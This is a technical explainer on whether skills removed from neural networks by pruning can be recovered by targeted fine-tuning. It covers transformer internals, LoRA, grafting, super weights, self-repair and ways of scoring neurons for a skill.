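# Recovering pruned skills in neural networks by targeted fine-tuning

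## Neurons, weights, pruning and fine-tuning

A neural network computes with a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values come from training. Pruning deletes some of those numbers or sets them to zero. A pruned network can lose a skill, such as arithmetic, coding or recognising place names, and further training often brings the skill back.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then zeroed the half of its neurons most closely tied to place names, and the model could no longer do the task. After two epochs of retraining (passes through the training examples), it did the task almost as well as before.

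When a network stops showing a skill after pruning and shows it again after fine-tuning, it is unclear where in the network the skill was. Pruning may have removed the skill itself or something the model needed in order to show it, and fine-tuning may have restored the old skill or taught a new one from scratch. Answering these questions depends on what a neuron is, what pruning does to it and which parameters a training step can change.

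### Inside a transformer layer

Most of the models in this field are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The original model used 512 numbers per token; large current models use thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Because the layers work by addition, a transformer with large pieces missing still produces output. The missing pieces drop out of the sum, and the rest of the sum still reaches the next layer.

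Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens using several heads that run in parallel. For a given token, a head scores the tokens available to it by comparing a "query" vector with their "key" vectors, turns the scores into proportions, and uses these to compute a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values". An output matrix converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Because the heads run independently and their results are added together, a researcher can delete one head and leave the others intact.

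The feed-forward part handles each token's vector on its own. In its plain form it computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b)$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets called biases, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. (Many models add a second bias at the end.) The vector in the middle, between the two matrices, is wider than the one that came in: 2,048 numbers against 512 in the original transformer. Each of those middle numbers is a neuron's activation.

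Neuron $i$ thus owns one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, its input weights, and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, its output weights. Its activation is $a_i = \sigma(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x + b_i)$, and the layer's output is the sum of all the output columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i$$

The row determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the column determines what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat the pair as a memory entry, with the row as the key and the column as the stored value. They also point out that the feed-forward part holds about two-thirds of the weights in a classic layer. With vectors of width $d$, it has about $8d^2$ weights, and the attention part has about $4d^2$. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024),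 in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave this memory interpretation as a reason for pruning these middle neurons to remove a skill.

Current models mostly use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought into the transformer:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. This variant is called SwiGLU. Shazeer did not explain why it worked better and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) is one of the later attempts to explain it. According to *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted gated form, used by Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral.

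A gated neuron has three sets of weights: a row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, all with the same index. Deleting the neuron means deleting all three. Gated neurons also differ from ReLU neurons in the sign of their activations, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the neuron can only add its output column. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its output column in some contexts and subtract it in others. Counting only positive activations therefore misses part of what such a neuron does.

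Some models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a mixture of experts. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) describes this design as several smaller feed-forward networks in parallel, with a router that selects which of them to run for each token. Each expert has its own weights and therefore its own neurons in the sense above.

Papers use the word "neuron" for different units, though. The numbering in Lo and colleagues' tables suggests that their neurons are entries of each layer's output vector, not the middle units of the feed-forward part. Pochinkov and Schoots also refer to attention neurons, meaning single entries of the vectors inside a head. To interpret a claim that "half the neurons" are gone, a reader therefore needs to know which units the experimenters counted.

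### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is 1.39 when that probability is 0.25, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0 when it is 1.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope states how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. One update step moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

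$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.500 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.498. Practical optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step using its past gradients, but the direction still comes from the slopes. The data does not move a weight whose slope is exactly zero, even if a different value would be more useful. Each slope also depends on the current values of the other weights, so pruning one part of a network changes the direction in which training moves the rest.

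Pre-training repeats this step over a huge, general body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and repeats the step on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. An experimenter can also restrict the changes with a mask, which is a list with a zero or a one for each weight. Multiplying the gradient by the mask freezes every weight whose entry is zero.

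"Targeted fine-tuning" can mean training on data for one skill, training only chosen weights, or both. Training all the weights on data for one skill can show that a model regains that skill, but it gives little direct evidence about which weights were responsible. Training only a few chosen weights and freezing the rest gives better evidence, because any gain must come from changes to those few.

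LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit into a much smaller number of parameters. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, they compute

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. (The full recipe also multiplies $BA$ by a constant.) A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights; a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the product is zero and the model behaves at first exactly as it did before. After training, the user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the result as an ordinary model.

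Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices and kept the feed-forward weights frozen. Later descriptions, such as the one in *BaLoRA* (2026), apply it to every linear layer. Two studies that both report recovering a skill with LoRA may therefore have changed quite different parts of the network.

### Kinds of pruning

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as an attention head or a neuron with all its input and output weights. Unstructured pruning is more precise, but it leaves scattered zeros that ordinary hardware can't use to gain much speed. Semi-structured pruning, also called N:M pruning, is a compromise that keeps a fixed number of weights in each small group, such as two in every four. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) describes it as a way to gain hardware speed while preserving accuracy.

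Pochinkov and Schoots delete a feed-forward neuron by setting its input weights, bias and output weights to zero, which removes the neuron's term from the sum that makes up the layer's output. They chose whole neurons over single weights because they wanted to find out whether skills separate from one another inside the model, rather than to make the model smaller.

Recovery depends heavily on whether later training is allowed to change the weights that pruning set to zero. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined deleting a parameter as setting it to zero and freezing it there, but they also mentioned a variant in which deleted parameters can adapt again. A returning skill has to use the surviving weights if the zeros are frozen, whereas the variant lets training give the deleted weights new values.

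The same work is the usual starting point for pruning guided by importance, though it cites a slightly earlier method by Mozer and Smolensky that trimmed networks by "relevance". Before it, researchers commonly deleted the smallest weights, on the assumption that small weights matter little. Le Cun and colleagues instead defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the loss that deleting it would cause. Measuring this directly would require deleting each weight separately and retesting the network, so they estimated it from the curvature of the loss. They trained the network, scored every weight, deleted some of the lowest-scoring ones, then retrained and repeated the process.

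That recipe is iterative. One-shot pruning scores everything once, on the intact model, and makes all the deletions together. The scores can go out of date as deletions accumulate, because a weight that was redundant in the intact model may become essential once its neighbour is gone. Pochinkov and Schoots give a related reason for pruning in small steps. When one part of a model is removed, a backup part sometimes takes over its function, and rescoring can find the backup. They only recompute the scores between rounds, whereas the 1989 method of Le Cun and colleagues also retrains the network, which may restore a damaged skill before the next cut.

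Most scoring methods need calibration data, a small set of examples that the researcher runs through the model to estimate importance. For general-purpose pruning, this is typically a sample of the pre-training text. Calibration data affects which weights are kept, even though the model isn't trained on it. If the sample contains no arithmetic, the method will tend to give low scores to weights that matter only for arithmetic and select them for pruning.

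Pruning and retraining can require very little data. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) used 32 examples from each dataset to decide what to prune and 1.5 million tokens from each to retrain the model. They retrained by distillation, in which the pruned model learns to match the token probabilities of a second model, the teacher. This makes it harder to tell what was recovered, since some of the regained ability may come from the teacher. Other researchers retrain on correct answers, with full fine-tuning or LoRA.

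### Why people prune, and what unlearning means

The most common reason to prune a model is to make it smaller, so that it needs less memory and can run faster. Salim and colleagues call pruning followed by a recovery stage the standard recipe for compressing large language models. Other researchers prune to study a model. They delete parts and observe which abilities fail, or remove everything a task does not need until only the circuit responsible for it remains. Still others prune to remove an ability, such as one that helps people do harm.

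Pruning to compress a model deletes the weights that matter least, and the return of any lost skills counts as success. When the goal is to remove a skill, pruning instead deletes the weights that matter most for that skill, so the pruning has failed if the skill returns.

This kind of removal is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific skill, without training a new model from scratch. The term first referred to cancelling the influence of particular training examples, often for privacy reasons, and Pochinkov and Schoots widened it to cover abilities such as writing code. An alternative to deletion is to fine-tune the model by gradient ascent on examples of the unwanted skill, which raises the loss on them.

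Either way, the experimenter needs two sets of examples. The target set, which many papers call the forget set, contains examples of the skill to remove. The retain set represents everything that should stay intact. Pochinkov and Schoots used code from GitHub as a target set and the Pile, a large general text collection, as its retain set. For images, they used pictures of birds as the target set and the other classes in the same collection as the retain set.

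The code and general-text sets are hard to separate. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out text labelled as coming from GitHub, but they acknowledged that some code remained. Even a perfect filter would leave some overlap, because code contains English comments and ordinary prose contains brackets, numbers and lists. Weights used for both code and prose will score as important on both sets, and no choice of examples will assign them cleanly to one skill.

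## What it means for parameters to carry a skill

When researchers say that certain parameters carry a skill, they may mean that the parameters are necessary, sufficient, or specific. Parameters are necessary if deleting them destroys the skill, sufficient if their values alone supply the skill to a network that lacks it, and specific if deleting them spares other skills. A set of parameters can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so each claim needs its own experiment.

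### Tests and controls

To test whether a set of parameters is necessary for a skill, an experimenter deletes the set and measures the skill on held-out examples. A lower score is weak evidence by itself, because deleting almost any large set of parameters does some damage. As a control, the experimenter also deletes the same number of parameters at random, preferably matching the set's count in each layer and each kind of matrix, and repeats this with several random draws. The set is necessary to the extent that deleting it lowers the score more than the random deletions do.

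To test whether a set of parameters is sufficient for a skill, the experimenter copies their values from a network that has the skill (the donor) into a network of the same shape that lacks it (the base), then measures the skill there. The experimenter compares this score with the base's score when nothing is copied in and its score when the same number of randomly chosen parameters are copied from the donor instead. The result holds only for that base. A few thousand weights may enable a model that can already process English to classify film reviews, but they would do nothing in a network whose other weights are all zero.

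To test specificity, the experimenter deletes the set and measures skills other than the target. Random deletion again shows how much general damage to expect. A stricter control is to delete a set that the same method picked for a different skill. If deleting the arithmetic set ruins arithmetic but not place names, and deleting the place-name set does the reverse, then general fragility can't explain either result. The conclusion still depends on which other skills the experimenter tests, because a set that looks specific to arithmetic when compared only with history questions may also be used for dates and code.

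The invented figures below show how the answers can differ. A model has learned arithmetic by fine-tuning, and a scoring method ranks 500 of its neurons as the most important for arithmetic. The base is the same model before fine-tuning, and guessing scores about 10% on the arithmetic test.

| Network | Arithmetic | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 80% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, 500 chosen neurons deleted | 15% | 68% |
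| Fine-tuned model, 500 random neurons deleted | 78% | 69% |
| Base | 10% | 70% |
| Base with the 500 chosen neurons copied in | 14% | 70% |
| Base with 500 random neurons copied in | 11% | 70% |

The chosen neurons are necessary for arithmetic and fairly specific to it, but far from sufficient. Perhaps they handle one step of the calculation, such as carrying a digit, and fine-tuning put the other steps elsewhere in the network. Neurons can also be sufficient without being necessary, for example when the network contains a second copy of the same mechanism.

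### Grafting: a test of sufficiency

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, built a sufficiency test that they call grafting. They take a pre-trained model with parameters $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, the same model after fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and a mask $\gamma$ of zeros and ones. The grafted model is

$$\bar\theta(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

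The grafted model uses a parameter's fine-tuned value where the mask has a one and its pre-trained value everywhere else. It gets no further training, so whatever it can do comes from values that ordinary fine-tuning had already produced.

The difficulty is finding the mask, which has about a hundred million entries. Panigrahi and colleagues wanted the mask with the lowest task loss among those with only a few ones. Gradient descent can't step from zero to one, so they let each entry vary in between and gave it a trainable number $S_i$:

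$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}} \odot (1-\sigma(S)) + (1-\gamma_{\text{base}}) \odot \sigma(S)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The starting mask $\gamma_{\text{base}}$ marks the 0.001% of parameters that moved furthest during fine-tuning. At first $\sigma(S)$ is close to zero, so $\gamma$ nearly equals the starting mask. Raising $S_i$ flips entry $i$, removing the parameter from the mask if it was there and adding it if it wasn't. The search ran for only 100 steps, which kept the number of flips small.

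They applied this to the language model RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, including judging the sentiment of a review, sorting news by topic and recognising paraphrases. Each region contained at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500. They tested 12 of the tasks with 4,096 training examples per class. On tasks with one input sentence, the fine-tuned models averaged 92.0% and the grafted models 91.3%. On tasks with two, the averages were 84.3% and 80.9%. Every graft in this setting kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned score. With 64 examples per class, three of the 13 grafts kept only 93 or 94%.

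"95% of the score" sounds better than it should, because the pre-trained model could already do part of some tasks. The random-region control makes this visible. Panigrahi and colleagues ran it on four tasks, for which they also retrained the learned region alone, starting again from the pre-trained values:

| Task | Random graft | Learned graft | Region retrained alone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
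| SST-2 (sentiment) | 77.8 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| AG News (topic) | 65.8 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 50.7 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions; F1 score) | 51.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 79.6 |

On SST-2, copying in a random set of parameters already gives 77.8%, so a fairer measure counts only the gain over the random graft. By that measure, the QNLI region recovers 34.0 of 37.3 points, or 91%. Across the four tasks, recovery ranges from 88% to just over 100%, even though each region contains only one in ten thousand of the model's parameters.

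A region made up of the parameters that had changed most performed much worse than one chosen by the learned mask, especially when the region was small. A parameter can evidently change a lot during fine-tuning without contributing much to the task, so the size of the change is a poor indicator of which parameters carry the skill.

The region can also learn the task when retrained, reaching 87.4% on QNLI, against 84.7% for the graft and 88.0% for full fine-tuning. But the retrained region seems to have learned a different solution. Panigrahi and colleagues tested the QNLI-trained models on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The grafted model scored 80.1%, the retrained region 66.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 62.1%. The graft and the retrained region use exactly the same positions in the network and do about equally well on QNLI,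 yet they score quite differently on this related task. Recovering a score by training the right weights is therefore weak evidence that the old values or the old method were also recovered.

Training a particular set of parameters can teach a model a skill even when ordinary fine-tuning puts that skill elsewhere. BitFit, which trains only a model's biases, reaches 87.8% on QNLI, but copying the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model transfers little of the skill.

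Whether a small region exists depends on the training procedure. The results above come from plain gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, they found no small region that performed well. They recovered one by adding a penalty on the total distance parameters moved from their pre-trained values, $\lVert\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert_1$, with a weight of 0.001. Training on several tasks at once also produced small regions under AdamW, without the penalty. They speculate that having to do well on many tasks leads to greater separation between a model's skills.

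They also ran something close to a specificity test in that many-task setting, fine-tuning one model on eight datasets and learning a separate region for each. The regions barely overlapped, and copying one into the pre-trained model helped only with its own task and closely related tasks. The region for MRPC, a paraphrase task, helped with QQP, but the QQP region did not help with MRPC. These results show that copying a region doesn't transfer unrelated skills, but not that deleting it would leave those skills intact.

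Grafting locates what fine-tuning added, which is only a small part of what the skill uses. Fewer than 8,500 parameters can't store the vocabulary and grammar needed to judge a film review. The region works because the other 99.99% of the model can already process English. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the parameters outside the region to zero instead of their pre-trained values, even regions containing 90% of the model failed. Pruning could therefore destroy the skill without removing any parameter in the region. Grafting also requires copies of the model from before and after it learned the skill. Arithmetic learned during pre-training has no obvious "before" copy, because no copy of the model differs only in lacking arithmetic.

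### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

Ordinary fine-tuning shifts most of the weights a little, so finding a small region takes a search. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, can leave most of them unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after such training, in which they included methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same, compared with only 6 to 15% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples. The changed weights were spread over nearly every matrix in the network, so the training had not confined its changes to a small region.

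They then noted which weights had changed and trained only those, beginning again from the starting model. With the two algorithms they tried, the resulting models matched the fully trained ones on 94% and 90.5% of their weights and did slightly better on tests, scoring, for example, 72.2% against 69.8% on a set of mathematics problems. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

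Later measurements weakened the idea that the other weights had played no part in training. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that a fixed threshold miscounts because these models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Using a probe equivalent to checking for exact equality, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged in a newer set of models. When they raised the learning rate, most of this apparent sparsity disappeared.

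In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored BF16 values stay the same because of rounding. An update changes the stored value only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step at their learning rate is about 0.000003. The training software also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which small steps add up, so the BF16 value may change much later. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) describes the same rounding problem and attributes slower training in BF16 to it.

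Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the middle of the network, both runs in a pair changed about 58% of the weights that at least one of them changed, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. So this kind of training favours certain weights, though only moderately. A skill may still depend on weights that training left unchanged, so counting changed weights helps show where training acted but gives very little information about which weights are safe to delete.

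### Weights that every skill needs

A necessity test on a single skill can be badly misleading, because a weight that the skill needs may also be needed for almost everything else the model does. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports individual weights like this in several language models. In Llama-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, the weight is one entry in the output matrix of an early feed-forward layer. Setting it to zero cut the average score on seven standard tests from 70.11% to 35.14%, which is about what guessing would score, since most of the tests are multiple choice. On the one test where the model has to produce a missing word itself, the score fell from 73.51% to 0.52%.

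The control, which was harsher than random deletion, spared the super weight and zeroed 7,000 of the largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight. The average fell only to 69.22%.

The super weight multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous entry in the residual stream that persists through all the later layers. Without the weight, the model shifts its predictions towards filler, roughly doubling the probability of "the" and raising that of a comma tenfold. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored that entry by hand, the average recovered to 50.09%, so losing the entry accounts for a little under half of the damage.

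Someone who deleted this weight and tested only arithmetic would correctly find that arithmetic depends on it, but would be wrong to call it an arithmetic weight. Only a specificity test, which also measures the effect on other skills, would reveal the mistake. A similar mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some experts matter particularly for mathematical reasoning, and that pruning them greatly lowers output quality. Someone who looked only at the mathematics score could mistake such an expert for a mathematics module.

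In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, zeroing two weights reduced accuracy on a four-choice science test from 60.6% to 27.0%. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights with no effect. But they didn't search those models for the activation spikes that reveal super weights, so the null result mainly shows that a weight's size is a bad guide to finding them.

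They also tested whether such important weights are good ones to train, and found that they are not. Training only the presumed super weights of OLMo-1B, from 100 up to 8,192 positions, left accuracy at chance, around 25%. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers raised it to 64.18%. The random run used a single seed, and the write-up is inconsistent about whether the trained positions were chosen by activation spikes or by a ranking by size, so the exact cause of the failure is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning. Restricting updates to the weights that dominate each matrix's main directions gave the worst results, while updating small weights away from those directions closely tracked full training. A network may depend heavily on a weight because the rest of the network has adjusted to its current value, in which case changing that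 weight alone does harm.

### Backup components

Necessity tests can also miss parts that matter. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studies self-repair, in which a later component makes up for an earlier one that an experimenter has removed. Its toy version has an input $u$, a component that passes the input on, $x = u$, and a later component $f$ that can react:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Deleting the first component means forcing $x$ to 0. If $f$ outputs 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, then with an input of 5, the intact network computes $5 + 0 = 5$. After the deletion it computes $0 + 5 = 5$. The output doesn't change, so the test scores the first component as irrelevant even though it produced the entire output in the intact network.

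A second toy circuit gives the same test result for a different reason. If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the earlier one. The intact network computes $5 - 5 = 0$ and the damaged one $0 + 0 = 0$, so the first component contributes nothing to the output. To tell this erasure from self-repair, a researcher has to compare what the later component does before and after the deletion. According to *The Hydra Effect*, both circuits are surprisingly good models of behaviour in real language models.

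The practical remedy is to delete the component and its backup together, because the skill may survive the loss of either one but not both. Pochinkov and Schoots rescored components between rounds of pruning for this reason.

Self-repair differs from recovery through fine-tuning because it happens within a single run of the model, without changing any weights. A score measured immediately after pruning therefore already includes any help from backup components. If that score is near zero and fine-tuning raises it, self-repair alone can't explain the rise, though training may have strengthened a backup that was too weak to help at first.

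### Neurons with several jobs

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it activates on many unrelated inputs. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) summarises one explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features as the activation pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting the second neuron leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two, which shared that neuron, identical.

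There is evidence of such sharing in language models. Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Yihong Liu and others on neurons that encode particular relations between things. Liu's team found that the same neurons served several relations, and that switching off one relation's neurons could impair another relation.

Specificity is a matter of degree, and it depends on the unit the experimenter deletes. Two skills that share every neuron may still use different combinations of activations, or different weights within those neurons. If a set of neurons fails the specificity test, deleting whole neurons can't separate the skills, but removing particular weights or combinations of activations might.

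### Skills built on other skills

Some skills overlap because one is part of the other. Michaud and colleagues studied this with an artificial task about parity, meaning whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input has a few control bits followed by many task bits, and each control bit has its own small group of task bits. If one control bit is on, the problem is called atomic, and the network must report the parity of that bit's group. If several are on, the problem is called composite, and the network must report the parity of all their groups taken together.

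One experiment used four groups of four bits, so the composite problem involved 16 bits. The researchers trained 40 small networks on a mixture of atomic and composite problems, and 27 learned the composite one within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on composite problems alone, and none learned it. Their explanation is that a network first learns the four small parities and then needs only the parity of those four answers, which is far easier than learning the parity of all 16 bits directly. They call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real data.

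If that explanation is right, there is a limit to how specific pruning can be, whatever scoring method is used. Flipping any one of the four small parities flips the composite answer, so deleting the neurons that compute one of them would ruin both the atomic skill and the composite skill. An experimenter who saw both scores collapse might conclude that the pruning was imprecise, even though it had removed exactly the right neurons. For the same reason, a composite skill that is hopeless to learn from composite examples alone may return quickly if its atomic parts have survived.

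Michaud and colleagues used that last point in a pruning experiment. They trained networks on two separate families of problems, each with three atomic skills and one composite, and then tried to keep the first composite skill while removing the second. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on the first skill, then deleted those with the smallest effect. Some neurons mattered for most of the problems in both families. Pruning quickly lowered accuracy on the first skill, but 1,000 further training steps on composite examples restored accuracy even at levels of pruning that had broken the skill. They argue that so few steps could not have taught the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. Even after the heaviest pruning that the first skill could tolerate, a little training often brought back some of the second skill too. The two skills were much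 more entangled with some random seeds than with others.

They then tried to concentrate the skill before pruning. They trained the networks further on the skill to be kept, adding a penalty known as group lasso to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights of one neuron, including its bias. The square root gives the length of the vector of these weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two neurons of length 1 have a total length of 2, while one neuron with the same sum of squares has a length of only 1.41. The penalty is therefore smaller when the weight is concentrated in a few neurons. It also pushes small neurons toward zero as strongly as large ones, so a neuron that contributes too little to the task shrinks all the way to zero.

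After 10,000 steps of this, Michaud and colleagues could prune much more heavily without losing the first composite skill, and they couldn't recover the second at any level of pruning. The penalty made the skill local rather than revealing where it had been. The extra training could also have erased the second skill by itself, so its loss can't be attributed entirely to pruning. As with AdamW and grafting, how neatly a skill separates from the rest of a network depends partly on what the experimenter did to the network beforehand.

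The results were less clear-cut on a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers pruned its neurons and residual-stream entries, keeping those that scored as most important for predicting Python code, and then trained the remainder on Python. The group-lasso penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and pruning and retraining without the penalty was more efficient overall. Pruning by score did less harm at first than the random-deletion control, but retraining closed the gap. With half the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream entries removed, the model pruned by score returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301 by the same step.

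There may be no compact set of Python neurons to find, or the scores may have been poor. The scores were quick estimates of the effect of deletion. When Michaud and colleagues checked them against real deletions, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual-stream entries, so part of the "scored" pruning was close to random. They tested the pruned language models only on Python, so it is unknown whether either kind of pruning removed anything else.

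## How neurons and weights are scored for a skill

The most direct way to score a neuron is to delete it, run the model again and see how much worse the model does. *NEAT* (2025), which compares ways of finding the neurons behind a concept, includes a score of this kind. It is the drop in the log-probability of the model's top prediction $w^*$ for a sentence $s$:

$$\Delta(n) = \log p(w^* \mid s) - \log p_{-n}(w^* \mid s)$$

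Here $p_{-n}$ is the probability after neuron $n$ is deleted. If deletion lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.25, the score is 0.69. This method requires one run of the model per neuron per example. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so scoring them all on 800 examples would take about 367 million runs. Researchers therefore first score neurons with methods that need less compute, then test deletion only on the highest-scoring ones.

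### Comparing activations on two kinds of text

Activation scores need two sets of text and one ordinary run of the model over each. Pochinkov and Schoots start from the observation that most feed-forward activations are close to zero on most inputs. They take a departure from zero as a sign that the neuron is passing on information, and they tried four ways to measure it: how often the activation is above zero, its mean absolute value, its root mean square and its standard deviation. The mean absolute value of neuron $n$ on a dataset $D$ is

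$$I_{\text{abs}}(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z(d)|$$

where $z(d)$ is the activation on item $d$. The neuron's score is then a ratio:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{target}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A score of 3 for code means the neuron is about three times as active on code as on general text.

The four measures can score the same neurons differently. A neuron that alternates between 0 and 2 has the same mean absolute activation as one that is always at 1, but their standard deviations are 1 and 0. Pochinkov and Schoots found that the choice of measure made little difference in some models but a considerable one in others. Mean absolute activation performed well most consistently, so they used it for their main results.

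Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, use a standardised difference instead:

$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target},n} - \mu_{\text{other},n}}{\sigma_n + \epsilon}$$

They ran 800 prompts from each dataset through models specialised for mathematics or code, and averaged each neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of each prompt. The two $\mu$ terms are the means of these averages over the target prompts and over the other prompts, and $\sigma_n$ is their standard deviation over all prompts.

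The ratio and the difference can rank the same two neurons in opposite orders:

| Neuron | Mean on target text | Mean on other text | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.50 |

If both neurons have the same spread, the standardised difference ranks B as more specific to the target, while the ratio ranks A higher. The ratio measures the proportion of a neuron's usual activity that remains on target text, which is two-thirds for A and half for B. The standardised difference measures how far the average shifts relative to the neuron's normal variation, and A's average drops further. Both neurons are more active on the other text, so neither is a good candidate for a target-specific neuron.

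Siam and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring neurons to keep the target skill, while Pochinkov and Schoots delete the highest-scoring ones to remove it. Given only A and B, both procedures would delete A first, because A scores lower than B under the first method and higher than B under the second.

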